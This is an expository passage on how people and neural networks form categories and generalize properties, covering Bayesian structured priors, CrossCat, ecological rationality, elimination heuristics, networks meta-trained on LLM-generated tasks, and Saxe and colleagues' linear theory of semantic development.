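Kemp and Tenenbaum explain this flexibility by keeping Bayes' rule and changing the prior. Each prior combines a structure that arranges the animals with a process that distributes properties over it, and the tree with smoothly varying properties is one such combination. With other combinations, a single premise about cheetahs leads to four different conclusions:

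| New fact about cheetahs | Structure and process | Most likely to share it |
|---|---|---|
| They have enzyme X132 | Taxonomic tree; neighbours share properties | Lions |
| They need about 15 g of sodium a week | Line from light to heavy; neighbours share properties | Gazelles |
| They are heavy enough to trigger most pit traps | Line from light to heavy; everything past a threshold has the property | Giraffes |
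| They carry leptospirosis | Food web; disease passes from prey to predator | Hyenas |

The sodium and pit-trap examples use the same line of animals but different processes. The need for sodium depends on being close to a certain weight, so animals of similar weight share it. A trap requires a minimum weight, so if cheetahs can set it off, any heavier animal can. Kemp and Tenenbaum compared the two processes on four sets of judgements about threshold properties, such as having skin tougher than most synthetic fibres. Predictions from the threshold process correlated with people's judgements at 0.88 to 0.96, while predictions from the process in which neighbours on the line share properties correlated at only 0.09 to 0.57.

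In the food-web model, each species can catch a disease from outside the web with probability *b*, and an infected prey species passes it to a predator with probability *t*. Kemp and Tenenbaum set *b* to 0.1 and *t* to 0.6. Suppose the web contains only gazelles and the lions that eat them. If gazelles have the disease, lions escape it only by avoiding both sources, so

P(lions have it, given that gazelles do) = 1 − (0.9 × 0.4) = 0.64

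In the other direction, the lions may have caught the disease elsewhere. The probability that both species have it is 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064. The probability that lions have it and gazelles don't is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So

P(gazelles have it, given that lions do) = 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.09) = 0.42

The inference from prey to predator is stronger than the reverse, as it was for the fishermen. The tree model can't reproduce this difference because it is symmetric.

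Kemp and Tenenbaum tested the two models on experiments in which people studied two small food webs and then judged arguments about a new disease and a new gene. For the disease, the food-web model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.83 and 0.80, compared with 0.23 and 0.20 for the tree model. For the gene, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.90 for the tree model and 0.33 and −0.08 for the food-web model. This is strong evidence that people use different knowledge for the two properties, and that a short lesson on which animals eat which is enough to produce the fishermen's pattern. But the researchers decided to match the web with the disease and the tree with the gene, and the model has no mechanism for making that choice.

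### Learning several classifications from one table

The experimenters also supplied the food webs, whereas people often have to discover classifications for themselves. To group things, a learner needs to know which properties matter, but the properties that matter are the ones that the groups explain. Shafto, Kemp and colleagues (2011), in *A probabilistic model of cross-categorization*, propose that people work out both at once. Their model, CrossCat, sorts the properties into sets and, for each set, sorts the objects into a separate system of categories. An invented table of eight foods shows how it works:

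| Foods | Starchy | From an animal | Rich in protein | Eaten in the morning | Served with coffee | Served with wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel, toast | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pasta, rice | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bacon, sausage | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steak, lamb | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

CrossCat scores each possible solution by multiplying three probabilities:

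score = P(sets of properties) × P(categories for each set) × P(table, given the sets and categories)

The first two are higher when there are few sets and few categories. The third is higher when the members of a category have the same properties. With Shafto and colleagues' settings, a property contributes a factor of 0.35 for a category of four foods if all four have it or all four lack it, but only 0.015 if two have it and two don't.

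Suppose the learner divides the foods into starches and meats and uses that division for all six properties. It fits the first three perfectly, but each of the other three applies to only half the foods in each category. Adding a second system, which divides the foods into breakfast foods and dinner foods, lowers the prior probability. Splitting the properties into these two sets lowers it by a factor of about 60, and dividing the foods a second time lowers it by another factor of about 880. But the second system replaces six bad fits, from three properties in two categories, with good ones that are each about 23 times more probable. Overall, the solution with two systems is about 3,100 times more probable than the starch and meat system alone. It is also about 12 times more probable than a single system with four small categories, one for each row of the table. Those four categories fit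 every property, but they leave it as a coincidence that bagels and pasta are both starchy.

Shafto and colleagues gave CrossCat a table of 22 animals and 106 features. It found a taxonomic system, with groups such as mammals and birds, and a roughly ecological one, with land, water and air predators and their prey. A third system contained features that were noisy or uninformative. The researchers then asked 25 students to sort the same animals in as many ways as they thought important. CrossCat's predictions of how often two animals would go together correlated with the students' sortings at 0.71, compared with 0.48 for a model limited to one system. A model that first picked out features that go together and then sorted the animals did about as well as CrossCat, at 0.70. An earlier experiment with drawings of bugs showed clearer differences between the models. When the bugs could be sorted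 by two completely cross-cutting systems, CrossCat's predictions correlated with the frequency of people's sortings at 0.91, the single-system model's at 0.16 and the feature-picking model's at −0.76.

In both experiments, the researchers first told participants that people can sort foods by type or by meal. The results therefore show that people can find a second classification on request, but are weaker evidence of whether they would look for one unprompted. CrossCat also assigns each property to only one system, although some properties depend on two. Having blubber, for example, is associated with both being a mammal and living in water.

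### When the property gives no clue

If someone knows only that bagels have "property P", the name doesn't favour either system. In CrossCat, the two systems in the food table are then equally probable, because each explains three known properties. If the learner ignores the possibility of a third system, the probability that toast has P is 0.83, since toast belongs with bagels in both systems. The probability is 0.67 for pasta and bacon, which each belong with bagels in only one system, and stays at 0.5 for steak, which belongs with bagels in neither. Further examples can make one system more probable than the other. If pasta has P and bacon doesn't, the odds are five to one that P follows the division into starches and meats.

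People tend to prefer taxonomy at first. Fishermen used it to reason about "a property called theta", and Kemp and Tenenbaum treat it as the default for animals, even when "enzyme X132" is replaced with "property P". One possible reason is that taxonomy may explain more of the known properties of animals than any other system does. In CrossCat, the probability that a new property belongs to a system, before any examples are seen, is proportional to the number of known properties that system already explains.

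How much people rely on a taxonomy depends on time as well as knowledge. In experiments that Coley, Shafto and colleagues describe, musicians and people without musical training rated arguments about which composers use "technique X" on a scale from 1 to 7. The untrained group gave an average of 4.45 to arguments that were strong according to a taxonomy of composers, and 2.80 to weak ones. The musicians' averages of 4.18 and 3.53 did not differ reliably. But under time pressure, other musicians gave 4.24 and 3.02, much like the untrained group. Experts seem to keep the taxonomy and fall back on it when they have no time to think of anything more specific. The groups were small, with 11 or 12 people each, and musicians may not treat "technique X" as a property they know nothing about, because they can think of actual techniques that two composers share.

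When the property doesn't indicate which classification to use, people can also choose one based on the things being compared. "Flies have property P, therefore bees have it" makes people think of biological similarity, but replacing "flies" with "flowers" makes them think of feeding.

An explanation can easily become circular when so many classifications are available. If people extend a property from tigers to hawks, a researcher can always say that they used a similarity that puts tigers near hawks. Medin, Gentner and Goldstone discuss a form of this objection, that similarity is too flexible to explain how people organise their concepts. The better experiments avoid the problem by measuring the classification separately, using sorting tasks, ratings of anatomy and behaviour, or facts about which fish eat which.

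A prediction also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for matching properties to classifications. Kemp and Tenenbaum acknowledge that their framework lacks one. They suggest that a reasoner must at least know that words like "hormone" and "gene" go with the taxonomy, and that "infection" and "toxin" go with the spread of disease. A researcher could write such a list beforehand, but it would have to vary with who is answering, since fishermen used the food chain to reason about a "disease" and students used the taxonomy.

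Kemp and Tenenbaum sketch a way to predict from the argument which classification people will use for a blank property P. Suppose 100 arguments are possible, 10 of them are strong according to the taxonomy, and a different 10 are strong according to the food web. A person might assume that an experimenter makes about half the questions strong, since a test full of weak arguments would be of little use. If P is a taxonomic property, the probability of being asked is then 0.5/10 = 0.05 for each strong argument and 0.5/90, or about 0.0056, for each weak one. The argument from horses to zebras is strong according to the taxonomy and weak according to the food web, so it is nine times as probable if P is taxonomic as it is if P is a disease that spreads through the food web. The reverse is true of the argument from gazelles to lions.

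This method uses only the two classifications and the question, not the person's answer, so it isn't circular. Kemp and Tenenbaum left testing it to future experiments. It assumes that somebody chose the question with a purpose, which isn't true when a learner comes across a property by chance.

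## Why categories fitted to one environment can mislead in another

The fishermen reasonably expected a disease to spread from infected sea creatures to their predators, because an animal can catch a disease from its prey. The same reasoning would do badly on a fish farm where every tank gets the same pellets, because it would no longer match how disease spreads.

*Ecological rationality* is the fit between a way of inferring and the environment in which someone uses it. The idea owes much to Herbert Simon, who compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, contrast it with *coherence*, or obeying the laws of logic and probability. People are incoherent if they find it more probable that all birds have sesamoid bones than that ostriches have them. But coherent reasoning can still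 lead to serious mistakes. A forager who believes that all white mushrooms are safe, and concludes that this white mushroom is safe, is coherent but may be poisoned. Todd and Gigerenzer instead judge a strategy by how accurate it is in real environments, how fast it is and how little information it needs.

In his *rational analysis*, the psychologist John Anderson also starts from the environment, but he works out the best possible answer there without specifying the mental steps that would lead to it. Todd and Gigerenzer look for those steps, and accept a simple procedure that does well enough.

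### Categories as a means of prediction

Anderson applied rational analysis to categories in 1991. In his account, good categories are the ones that best predict properties the learner hasn't observed yet. If F stands for the properties someone has observed in a thing, and j for one they haven't, then

P(j | F) = Σₖ P(k | F) × P(j | k)

The learner takes each category k, multiplies the probability that the thing belongs to it by the probability that its members have property j, and adds up the results.

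Suppose a learner has seen ten birds and ten mammals. All the birds lay eggs and nine of them fly. None of the mammals lay eggs, and one, a bat, flies. A new animal flies past. Nine of the ten known flyers are birds, so the probability that it lays eggs is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Now suppose the learner had sorted the same animals into ten brown ones and ten grey ones, and that half of each group fly and half lay eggs. Seeing the new animal fly would not help the learner tell which group it belongs to, and the formula would give 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is no better than chance. By Anderson's criterion, birds and mammals are the better categories.

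*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) revises this criterion, proposing that people learn the categories that have the most *mutual information* with the properties they encounter, that is, the categories that most reduce uncertainty about those properties. In the example, knowing whether an animal is a bird or a mammal removes all of the uncertainty about eggs (1 bit) and roughly half of the uncertainty about flight (0.53 bits), while knowing its colour removes none. The paper also arranges categories in a hierarchy, whereas Anderson's main model had a single level.

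Under either criterion, which categories are good depends on the learner's environment. In a cave where nine flyers in ten are bats, the learner's 0.9 estimate that a flyer lays eggs would be far too high. That mistake is easy to correct, because birds still lay eggs and the learner only has to notice that birds are rarer here. Mistakes are harder to correct when the properties no longer occur together.

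### Clusters of properties

Goodman's puzzle left open why some categories work for induction and others don't. A popular answer appeals to the way the world is arranged:

1. Properties occur in clusters, because common causes hold them together.
2. A learner who meets enough examples acquires categories that match the clusters.
3. So when the learner extends a new property within one of these categories, the result tends to be right, at least in the environment that supplied the examples.

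The philosopher Richard Boyd called such groups *homeostatic property clusters*. Feathers, beaks, hollow bones and eggs occur together in birds because of common ancestry and the way birds develop. No single property is essential, so a penguin is still a bird even though it can't fly. Hilary Kornblith built an account of induction on a similar idea. According to Blackwell's synopsis of his book, he holds that induction gives knowledge because our innate psychological capacities fit the causal structure of the world. Unlike Goodman's appeal to entrenched words, this account explains why relying on certain categories should succeed.

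Some philosophers doubt that the clusters exist independently of how we classify things. Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, observes that recent accounts increasingly define kinds by how well they serve human inference. He finds this defensible, but argues that it fits better with the view that kinds are partly conventional than with traditional realism. This dispute matters less than it may seem for predicting how a learner will generalize, because Mill's zoologist and geologist both made good inferences from their fossils, regardless of whose groups were more natural.

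Human categories raise a more practical difficulty. In *On Boyd*, Hacking (1991) welcomes the theory of property clusters but resists treating kinds of people as natural kinds. In other work, he pointed out that people change in response to how others classify them, so naming a cluster can change it.

The step from clusters to matching categories is also open to objection, because a learner sees only a sample, and the sample may have clusters that the wider population lacks. Someone who has seen only white swans will put whiteness in the same cluster as long necks. Exposure also doesn't determine which properties the learner will attend to, and Kornblith relies on innate structure for that.

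The argument may be circular if it is used to justify induction. The philosopher Howard Sankey once defended induction by arguing that natural kinds best explain its reliability, and he acknowledges the worry that inference to the best explanation is itself a kind of induction. But the argument can still describe how learners reach correct conclusions, even if it doesn't prove that they are justified in drawing them.

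The most damaging objection to the conclusion is that "the environment" can mean almost anything. Boudry (2015), in *Can Evolution get us off the Hook?*, distinguishes two defences of people who reason badly in experiments. One is that the experiment is artificial and the same habits work in everyday life. The other is that the habits worked for our ancestors. Superstition, for example, may make sense in a hostile world where spotting causal patterns is useful. Anyone who can switch between these defences can make nearly any habit look well adapted by choosing the environment after seeing the mistake.

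The defence based on artificial tests has some merit. *Ecological Rationality in Structured Environments* points out that a test which gives every possible item equal weight will misjudge a strategy adapted to an environment where some items are much more common. Todd, Fiddick and Krauss reply to the general charge that researchers can specify the environments in which each strategy works, though this often takes mathematical analysis and computer simulation. That is a good reply when someone has specified those environments, but it doesn't help with a claim about ancestral life that nobody can check.

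### Categorization by elimination

Berretty, Todd and Blythe (1997), in *Categorization by Elimination*, proposed a strategy specific enough to test. It classifies an object with as few cues as possible:

1. Rank the cues by how accurately each one classifies known examples on its own.
2. Check the object's value on the best cue, and keep only the categories that go with that value.
3. Check the next cue, and keep only the categories that fit both. If none would remain, ignore this cue.
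4. Continue until one category remains. If the cues run out first, pick at random from what remains.

In the researchers' example, a medium-sized bird could be a crow, a jay or a hawk. If the next cue is a hooked beak, which eagles and hawks have, only hawks remain, and the process stops before reaching colour or tail length.

The researchers tested elimination on recordings of two animated bugs moving around a screen. The task was to use seven cues, such as speed, to identify which of six kinds of behaviour a recording showed, including pursuit, courtship and play. Elimination was right 65 percent of the time and used 3.8 cues on average. Adding up weighted votes from all seven cues gave 64 percent, and people scored 49 percent. A neural network scored 88 percent on the recordings it had trained on but fell to 68 percent on new ones, where the other methods scored around 56 percent.

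The methods trained on half of each standard dataset and classified the other half. Elimination scored 92 percent on irises and 90 percent on wines, compared with the network's 97 and 96 percent. It beat the network at telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, 92 percent to 86. Elimination used about a quarter of the cues for irises and mushrooms, and about a sixth for wines.

Whether a few cues are enough depends on their relative importance. Suppose three cues have weights of 4, 2 and 1. The last two add up to 3, so they can never outweigh the first, and stopping after one decisive cue gives the same answer as weighing all three. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the last two add up to 5 and can outweigh the first, so stopping early sometimes gives a different answer.

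Ignoring cues can also improve accuracy, because a method that uses every detail of its examples will fit chance patterns in them. Todd and Gigerenzer report a comparison on 20 data sets. The task was to judge which of two things scored higher on some measure, such as which of two cities was larger. Multiple regression, a standard way of weighing all the cues, was right 77 percent of the time on the data used to fit it and 68 percent on new data. A rule that used only the best cue that distinguished the two options was right 75 percent of the time on the fitted data and 71 percent on new data.

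There is some evidence that people use elimination. Berretty (2001), in *Cue Preference in a Multidimensional Categorization Task*, trained four graduate students for five or six days, with 1,000 trials a day, to tell apart five categories that varied in nine ways, only three of which mattered. An elimination model fitted three of the students best, and a model that compares each item with remembered examples best fitted the fourth. But four people is a very small sample, and Donkin, Newell and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*, warn that conclusions about people's strategies depend heavily on the technique used to identify them.

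### A network trained on everyday tasks

Each of these studies tests one strategy on whatever data were available. A broader test would need thousands of tasks like those people meet in life, but no such collection existed. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) generated one with Claude 2, a language model Anthropic released in 2023. They asked it to name features and two categories that those features might distinguish. One of its answers was sodium, fat and protein, with the categories "healthy" and "unhealthy". They then asked it for examples with a value for each feature and a category label, such as "250, 15, 20, healthy". This produced 11,518 tasks with three features, 8,950 with four and 12,911 with six.

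To find out whether the generated tasks were realistic, the researchers compared them with 28 real datasets. A simple statistical classifier levelled off at about 75 percent accuracy on both the real and the generated tasks, but reached nearly 100 percent on artificial tasks made from a formula. The real and generated tasks also both had correlated features, and a few features provided much of the information needed to classify correctly, though both tendencies were weaker in the generated tasks.

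The researchers then trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, across all these tasks. The network sees one example at a time, predicts its category and then receives the correct answer. Training adjusts the parameters to increase

Σₜ log p(yₜ | x₁, …, xₜ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the list of features in example t and yₜ is its category. In other words, the network improves at using earlier examples in a task to predict later ones. After 500,000 rounds, the researchers froze the parameters. The network could still learn a new task, because its input included the examples so far. Training of this kind approximates the best possible learner for tasks from the same source, and the researchers call the result ERMI, for "ecologically rational meta-learned inference". They also trained a network of the same design on the artificial tasks, in which a weighted sum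 of uncorrelated features determines the category.

They compared both networks with people in three classic experiments. In the first, from 1961, people sort eight figures by rules that range from "all the black ones" to a rule with no pattern, which they have to memorise item by item. The mean squared error between ERMI's learning curves and people's was 0.03, compared with 0.26 for the artificially trained network. For that network, a rule that combines two features, such as "black triangles and white squares", was as hard to learn as the one with no pattern. This makes sense, since no weighted sum of the features can express such a rule, and the network was trained only on rules that are weighted sums.

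In another experiment, people first compared items with a typical member of each category and later relied more on specific examples they remembered. ERMI shifted in the same direction, but the artificially trained network did not. The remaining experiment tested seven new items after training on nine. ERMI favoured the same category as most people for six of the new items and was undecided about the seventh. The distance between its answers and people's was 0.29, compared with 0.67 for the artificially trained network.

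The researchers also used data from repetitions of two of the experiments to estimate the share of people whose choices each model explained best. Of the eight models compared on the sorting rules, ERMI best explained the choices of 43 percent of people, Anderson's 1991 model 41 percent and the artificially trained network 10 percent. The first two figures each have a margin of 5 points, so they are effectively tied. Of the seven models compared in the experiment on typical members and remembered examples, ERMI led with 32 percent, followed by a model based on remembered examples at 24 percent and one based on rules at 20 percent.

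*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 15 experiments, including some on numerical relationships and on choices between two options. About 75 percent of the relationships that Claude 2 generated were straight lines, and most of those sloped upwards. ERMI, the network fitted to these relationships, learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, as people do, with an average error of 0.53 on rising lines and 0.93 on falling ones. A network fitted to an environment of mostly rising lines therefore learns less accurately in an environment of falling ones.

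Three networks learned to make choices, each from a different set of tasks. The network whose tasks listed features in order of importance relied mainly on one feature. The network whose tasks had every feature pointing in the same direction weighted them all about equally, and the network trained without either regularity fell in between. People use the same strategies when they have the corresponding information.

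Jagadish and colleagues conclude that adapting to the statistics of everyday tasks is enough to explain much of human learning and decision making. Their best evidence is that networks of the same design differed after training on different tasks, which only the environment can explain. One reason for caution is that Anderson's model fits people's choices in the sorting experiment about as well as ERMI does, without training on any realistic tasks. ERMI also learns faster than people. In the experiment with seven new items, it took two blocks of trials to reach a pattern that took people 16 or more.

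It also isn't clear whose environment Claude 2's tasks represent. Many are about music and food, and Jagadish and colleagues found that they reflect American and Western life. The choice of language model matters a great deal, since OpenAI's GPT-4 produced tasks much like the artificial ones in a small preliminary test. Claude 2 also learned from text that people wrote, so its tasks may reflect human habits of thought as well as facts about the world. If people who write about food exaggerate the link between fat and ill health, a network trained on those tasks would resemble people because it copied their exaggeration, rather than because it learned the real relationship. But copying can't fully explain ERMI's resemblance to people, because Claude 2 itself matched human error rates in the sorting experiment less closely than ERMI did.

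### When a reliable cue reverses

A neural network's environment is its training data and its objective, the score that training improves. The data determine which properties occur together, and the objective determines which distinctions improve the score. For a network trained to predict mushroom prices, it helps to separate truffles from everything else, but not to separate a poisonous species from an edible one that nobody sells.

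Suppose a network learns to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones in a valley where half are edible. Of the edible ones, 90 percent have brown caps and 80 percent have a ring on the stem. Of the poisonous ones, 90 percent have white caps and 80 percent have no ring. Within each group, cap and ring are unrelated. Let c be +1 for a brown cap and −1 for a white one, and r be +1 for a ring and −1 for none. The weights that predict best are the logarithms of the odds, ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which gives

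score = 2.20c + 1.39r

The network classifies a mushroom as edible if the score is above zero. Colour has the larger weight, so it determines every classification, and the network is right 90 percent of the time.

In the next valley, 90 percent of the poisonous mushrooms are brown and 90 percent of the edible ones are white, the reverse of the first valley, while the ring is as reliable as before. The network is now right only 10 percent of the time, much worse than guessing. It still gives a brown mushroom with a ring a 97 percent probability of being edible, when the true probability is 31 percent. A network that used only the ring would be right 80 percent of the time in both valleys, but nothing in the first valley's data would have trained the network to ignore colour.

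With more cues, the network would make fewer errors in the second valley. If smell and gill shape were each as reliable as the ring, a network that weighed all four cues would be right 94 percent of the time in the first valley and 56 percent in the second. Elimination would do worse if it linked each colour only with its more common category, because it would decide on colour alone and its accuracy would fall from 90 percent to 10 percent. Relying on a few good cues makes a learner less sensitive to noise but more likely to err when the best cue reverses.

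Todd and Gigerenzer expect simple strategies to survive moderate changes, because important cues are likely to remain important. For example, April brings showers to northern places year after year. Cues often stay useful like this in nature, but less reliably in data that someone has collected. If one photographer took all the training pictures of poisonous mushrooms on a white table, the table would be an excellent cue in training but useless in a forest.

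The objection about choosing an environment afterwards is weaker for networks than for people. Nobody can inspect the savannah where our ancestors lived, but developers can examine training data before they use a network, at least when there isn't too much to search. They might find, for instance, that every coin a game-playing agent has collected was also yellow. This would show which cues the data don't distinguish, but not which of them the network will use. The mushroom calculation also assumes that training has found the best weights, whereas a real network reaches them through many small adjustments and learns some distinctions before others.

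## How a neural network forms categories from shared properties

The order in which a network learns distinctions depends on which properties occur together in its training data. In *Précis of Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2008) argue that people's categories form in a similar way. In their theory, people store what they know about canaries, for example, in the strengths of connections between simple units that work somewhat like neurons, rather than in a taxonomy like the one Collins and Quillian proposed. Experience changes these strengths a little at a time.

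A well-known example is a network designed by David Rumelhart. It receives an item, such as a canary, and a relation, such as "can", and has to produce the matching properties, such as flying and moving. The network forms its representation of the item in a *hidden layer* between the input and output. All the items start with nearly the same representation because the initial weights are small and random. Each error then changes the weights slightly. Canaries and robins share many properties, so these corrections move their representations in similar directions, while the representations of canaries and oaks move apart.

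The network learns to separate animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species. Infants seem to follow a similar course. In *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition*, Rogers and McClelland report that infants come to treat related things as similar even when they look quite different, first for broad categories and later for narrower ones.

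Simulations show that a network develops in this order, but they don't explain why. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains the order using a network simplified enough that its equations can be solved exactly.

### Splitting a table into modes

Their network has one input for each item, a hidden layer, and one output for each property. It is *linear*, which means that each layer only multiplies and adds. A small table is enough to show how it learns:

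| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard method called singular value decomposition splits any such table into *modes*. A mode consists of a strength s, a number v for each item and a number u for each property. It contributes s × u × v to each cell, and the contributions of all the modes add up to the original table:

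cell for property m and item i = Σₐ sₐ × uₘₐ × vᵢₐ

The modes here can be found from the number of properties the items share. Each item shares three with itself, two with the other member of its pair, and one with each item in the other pair. Each mode has a pattern across the four items that these counts multiply by a constant. For the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), the constant is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates animals from plants, it is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. For (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), which separate the members of each pair, it is 3 − 2 = 1. The modes' strengths are the square roots of these constants: √7 (about 2.65), √3 (about 1.73), 1 and 1.

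Adding the modes one level at a time gives these values for salmon:

| Modes included | Grows | Can move | Has roots | Can swim | Can fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Also animal or plant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With only the strongest mode, the network assigns salmon the average properties of all four items. Adding the next mode gives salmon the average properties of an animal, and adding the last two distinguishes it from a canary.

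### Why broad distinctions come first

In the network, each mode passes through two weights, *c* from the input to the hidden layer and *d* from there to the output. How much of the mode the network has learned is the product a = cd. Training changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error, s − a, multiplied by the other weight. If the two weights start out equal, the product grows according to

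τ × da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the pace of learning. Solving this gives the mode's learning curve, with a₀ as its starting value:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The curve is S-shaped. Growth is slow at first because *a* is tiny, then speeds up, and levels off as *a* approaches s. Because s is in the exponent, the network learns stronger modes sooner. If a₀ is 0.0001, the network has learned half of the mode shared by all the items after 1.9 units of τ, half of the animal-plant mode after 2.8, and half of the last two after 4.6.

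A network without a hidden layer has one weight, b, for each mode, and it follows τ × db/dt = s − b. Every mode reaches half its final strength at the same time, 0.69τ. The order of learning therefore depends on the two layers as well as the data.

To check that the result didn't depend on one small table, Saxe and colleagues generated data from a branching tree with items at the tips. Each property starts at the trunk as present or absent and has a small chance of switching at every branch. They proved that broader distinctions are always stronger in such data, so the network learns them first. Because the order depends on strength, broader distinctions don't come first in all data. People generally learn and use names like "bird" more readily than "animal" or "robin", and Saxe and colleagues show that a middle level can be the strongest if its categories have opposing properties.

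The theory also explains why the network temporarily makes mistakes that aren't in its data. In the table for salmon, the value for "can fly" rises from 0.25 to 0.5 before it falls to 0. The network never sees a flying salmon, but for a while it treats salmon as an average animal, and half the animals in its data fly. Children similarly go through a stage of believing that worms have bones, though nobody has taught them this. In the network without a hidden layer, no value rises and then falls.

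These results hold if learning is gradual, the inputs for different items are uncorrelated, and the weights start small and roughly equal in the two layers. Saxe and colleagues say their solution does not describe a network that already has substantial knowledge when training begins. It is therefore a better guide to how categories form in pre-training than to what happens during fine-tuning.

### Where a new property goes

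Suppose the network now learns that canaries have property X. Saxe and colleagues add an output for X and train only the weights from the hidden layer to that output, so nothing the network already knows changes. The new weights *w* start at zero. If hᵢ is the representation of the taught item, each step changes them by an amount proportional to

(1 − w · hᵢ) × hᵢ

Every step is a multiple of hᵢ, so *w* always points in the same direction as hᵢ. Training stops when the output for the taught item is 1, which happens when w = hᵢ / |hᵢ|². The output for any other item *j* is then

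X for item j = (hᵢ · hⱼ) / |hᵢ|²

This is the inner product of the two representations (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) divided by the squared length of the taught item's representation.

An item's representation has one number for each mode, √a × v, where the v's in each mode are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. After complete training, the four modes contribute 0.66, 0.43, 0.50 and 0 to the squared length of the canary's representation, which comes to 1.59. The inner product with salmon is 0.66 + 0.43 − 0.50 = 0.59, because the third mode separates the two animals. The inner product with oak is 0.66 − 0.43 = 0.23. Dividing both by 1.59 shows how far X spreads, and the same calculation works for earlier stages:

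| What the network has learned | Salmon | Oak |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mode shared by all | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The two broad modes | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| All four modes | 0.37 | 0.14 |

An immature network overextends the property because it doesn't yet distinguish canaries from salmon. The stages overlap. After 3.5 units of τ, for example, the network has learned 91 percent of the animal-plant mode and 10 percent of the last two, and it generalizes X to salmon at a strength of 0.91 and to oak at 0.24. Saxe and colleagues cite studies in which young children extend an animal's new property to its distant relatives, while older children extend it only to close ones. They compare the general pattern but don't fit the theory to the children's answers.

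The rule resembles the models of human induction described earlier. If several items have X, training the new weights gives the same estimate as Kemp and Tenenbaum's calculation with exact scores, with inner products in place of covariances. The network therefore also shows the diversity effect. But it reverses one asymmetry found in people, because the rule divides by the squared length of the taught item's representation, whereas Sloman's model divides by the squared length of the conclusion's features. With the same feature counts for tigers and buffaloes as before, a network trained on just those two animals extends a new property from tigers to buffaloes at 0.36 and from buffaloes to tigers at 0.41, although people tend to find the argument from tigers stronger.

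Fine-tuning usually changes the old weights too. If training on X also adjusts the weights from the canary's input to the hidden layer, at the same rate, the canary's representation grows longer and the new output weights can be smaller. X then generalizes to salmon at 0.33 and to oak at 0.13. The order is the same, but training on X also raises the network's outputs for all the canary's other properties by 14 percent.

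### When a grouping is too weak to learn

Psychologists have long said that people learn *coherent* categories, such as dogs, more easily than arbitrary ones, such as red things that can't swim. Coherence is hard to define without circularity, because a category's members and its important properties depend on each other. The network learns the members and the properties together, as CrossCat does, and Saxe and colleagues use this to define coherence.

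They consider a table of N₁ items and N₂ properties. Hidden in it is a category of K₁ items with K₂ characteristic properties. Each member has each of these properties with probability p, and everywhere else in the table a property occurs with a lower probability q. The category's coherence is

C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂)

In a very large table, the network does not learn the category at all if C is 1 or less. Random tables also contain modes that arise by chance, and a category this weak can't be distinguished from them.

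With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the first factor is 1. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 30 items and 30 properties then has a coherence of 0.71, which is too low, and one with 40 of each has a coherence of 1.26. Saxe and colleagues describe a category of that second size as easy to learn, which seems too generous because, by their own formula, what the network learns about the category's properties matches the true pattern at only 0.43, where 1 is perfect. If every member had all 40 properties, coherence would be 5.1 and the match would be 0.88.

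For categories in a hierarchy, Saxe and colleagues define coherence more simply as the strength of the corresponding mode, which depends on the whole table. In one of their examples, canaries and roses share an additional property, such as being brightly coloured. The two broad modes stay much the same, but the two weakest no longer separate the members of each pair. One of them now groups canaries and roses against salmon and oaks. With this property added to the table above, a new property taught to the canary reaches the rose at 0.26 instead of 0.14, and the salmon at 0.29 instead of 0.37, even though the salmon's own properties haven't changed. Predicting where a property will spread therefore requires looking at more than the two items involved.

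### What the linear theory leaves out

The linear network uses the same similarities for every property, so it would extend a pigment and a parasite from canaries to roses equally. People use different similarities for anatomy, behaviour and disease. Rumelhart's network is more flexible because it receives a relation along with each item, and the relation can change which similarities matter. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover context-dependent processing or reasoning about causes.

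The main prediction extends beyond linear networks. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) taught language models an invented taxonomy and recovered it from the models' representations. But a linear network can't compute a property that depends on a combination of inputs, such as one that is present when exactly one of two cues is present. In networks that can, learning depends on how easy a feature is to compute as well as how useful it is.

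In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained small networks to classify lists of 32 ones and zeros using two features. A single layer could extract the easy feature, while the harder one required combining inputs. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it predicted the correct label 80 percent of the time and the harder one did so 90 percent of the time.

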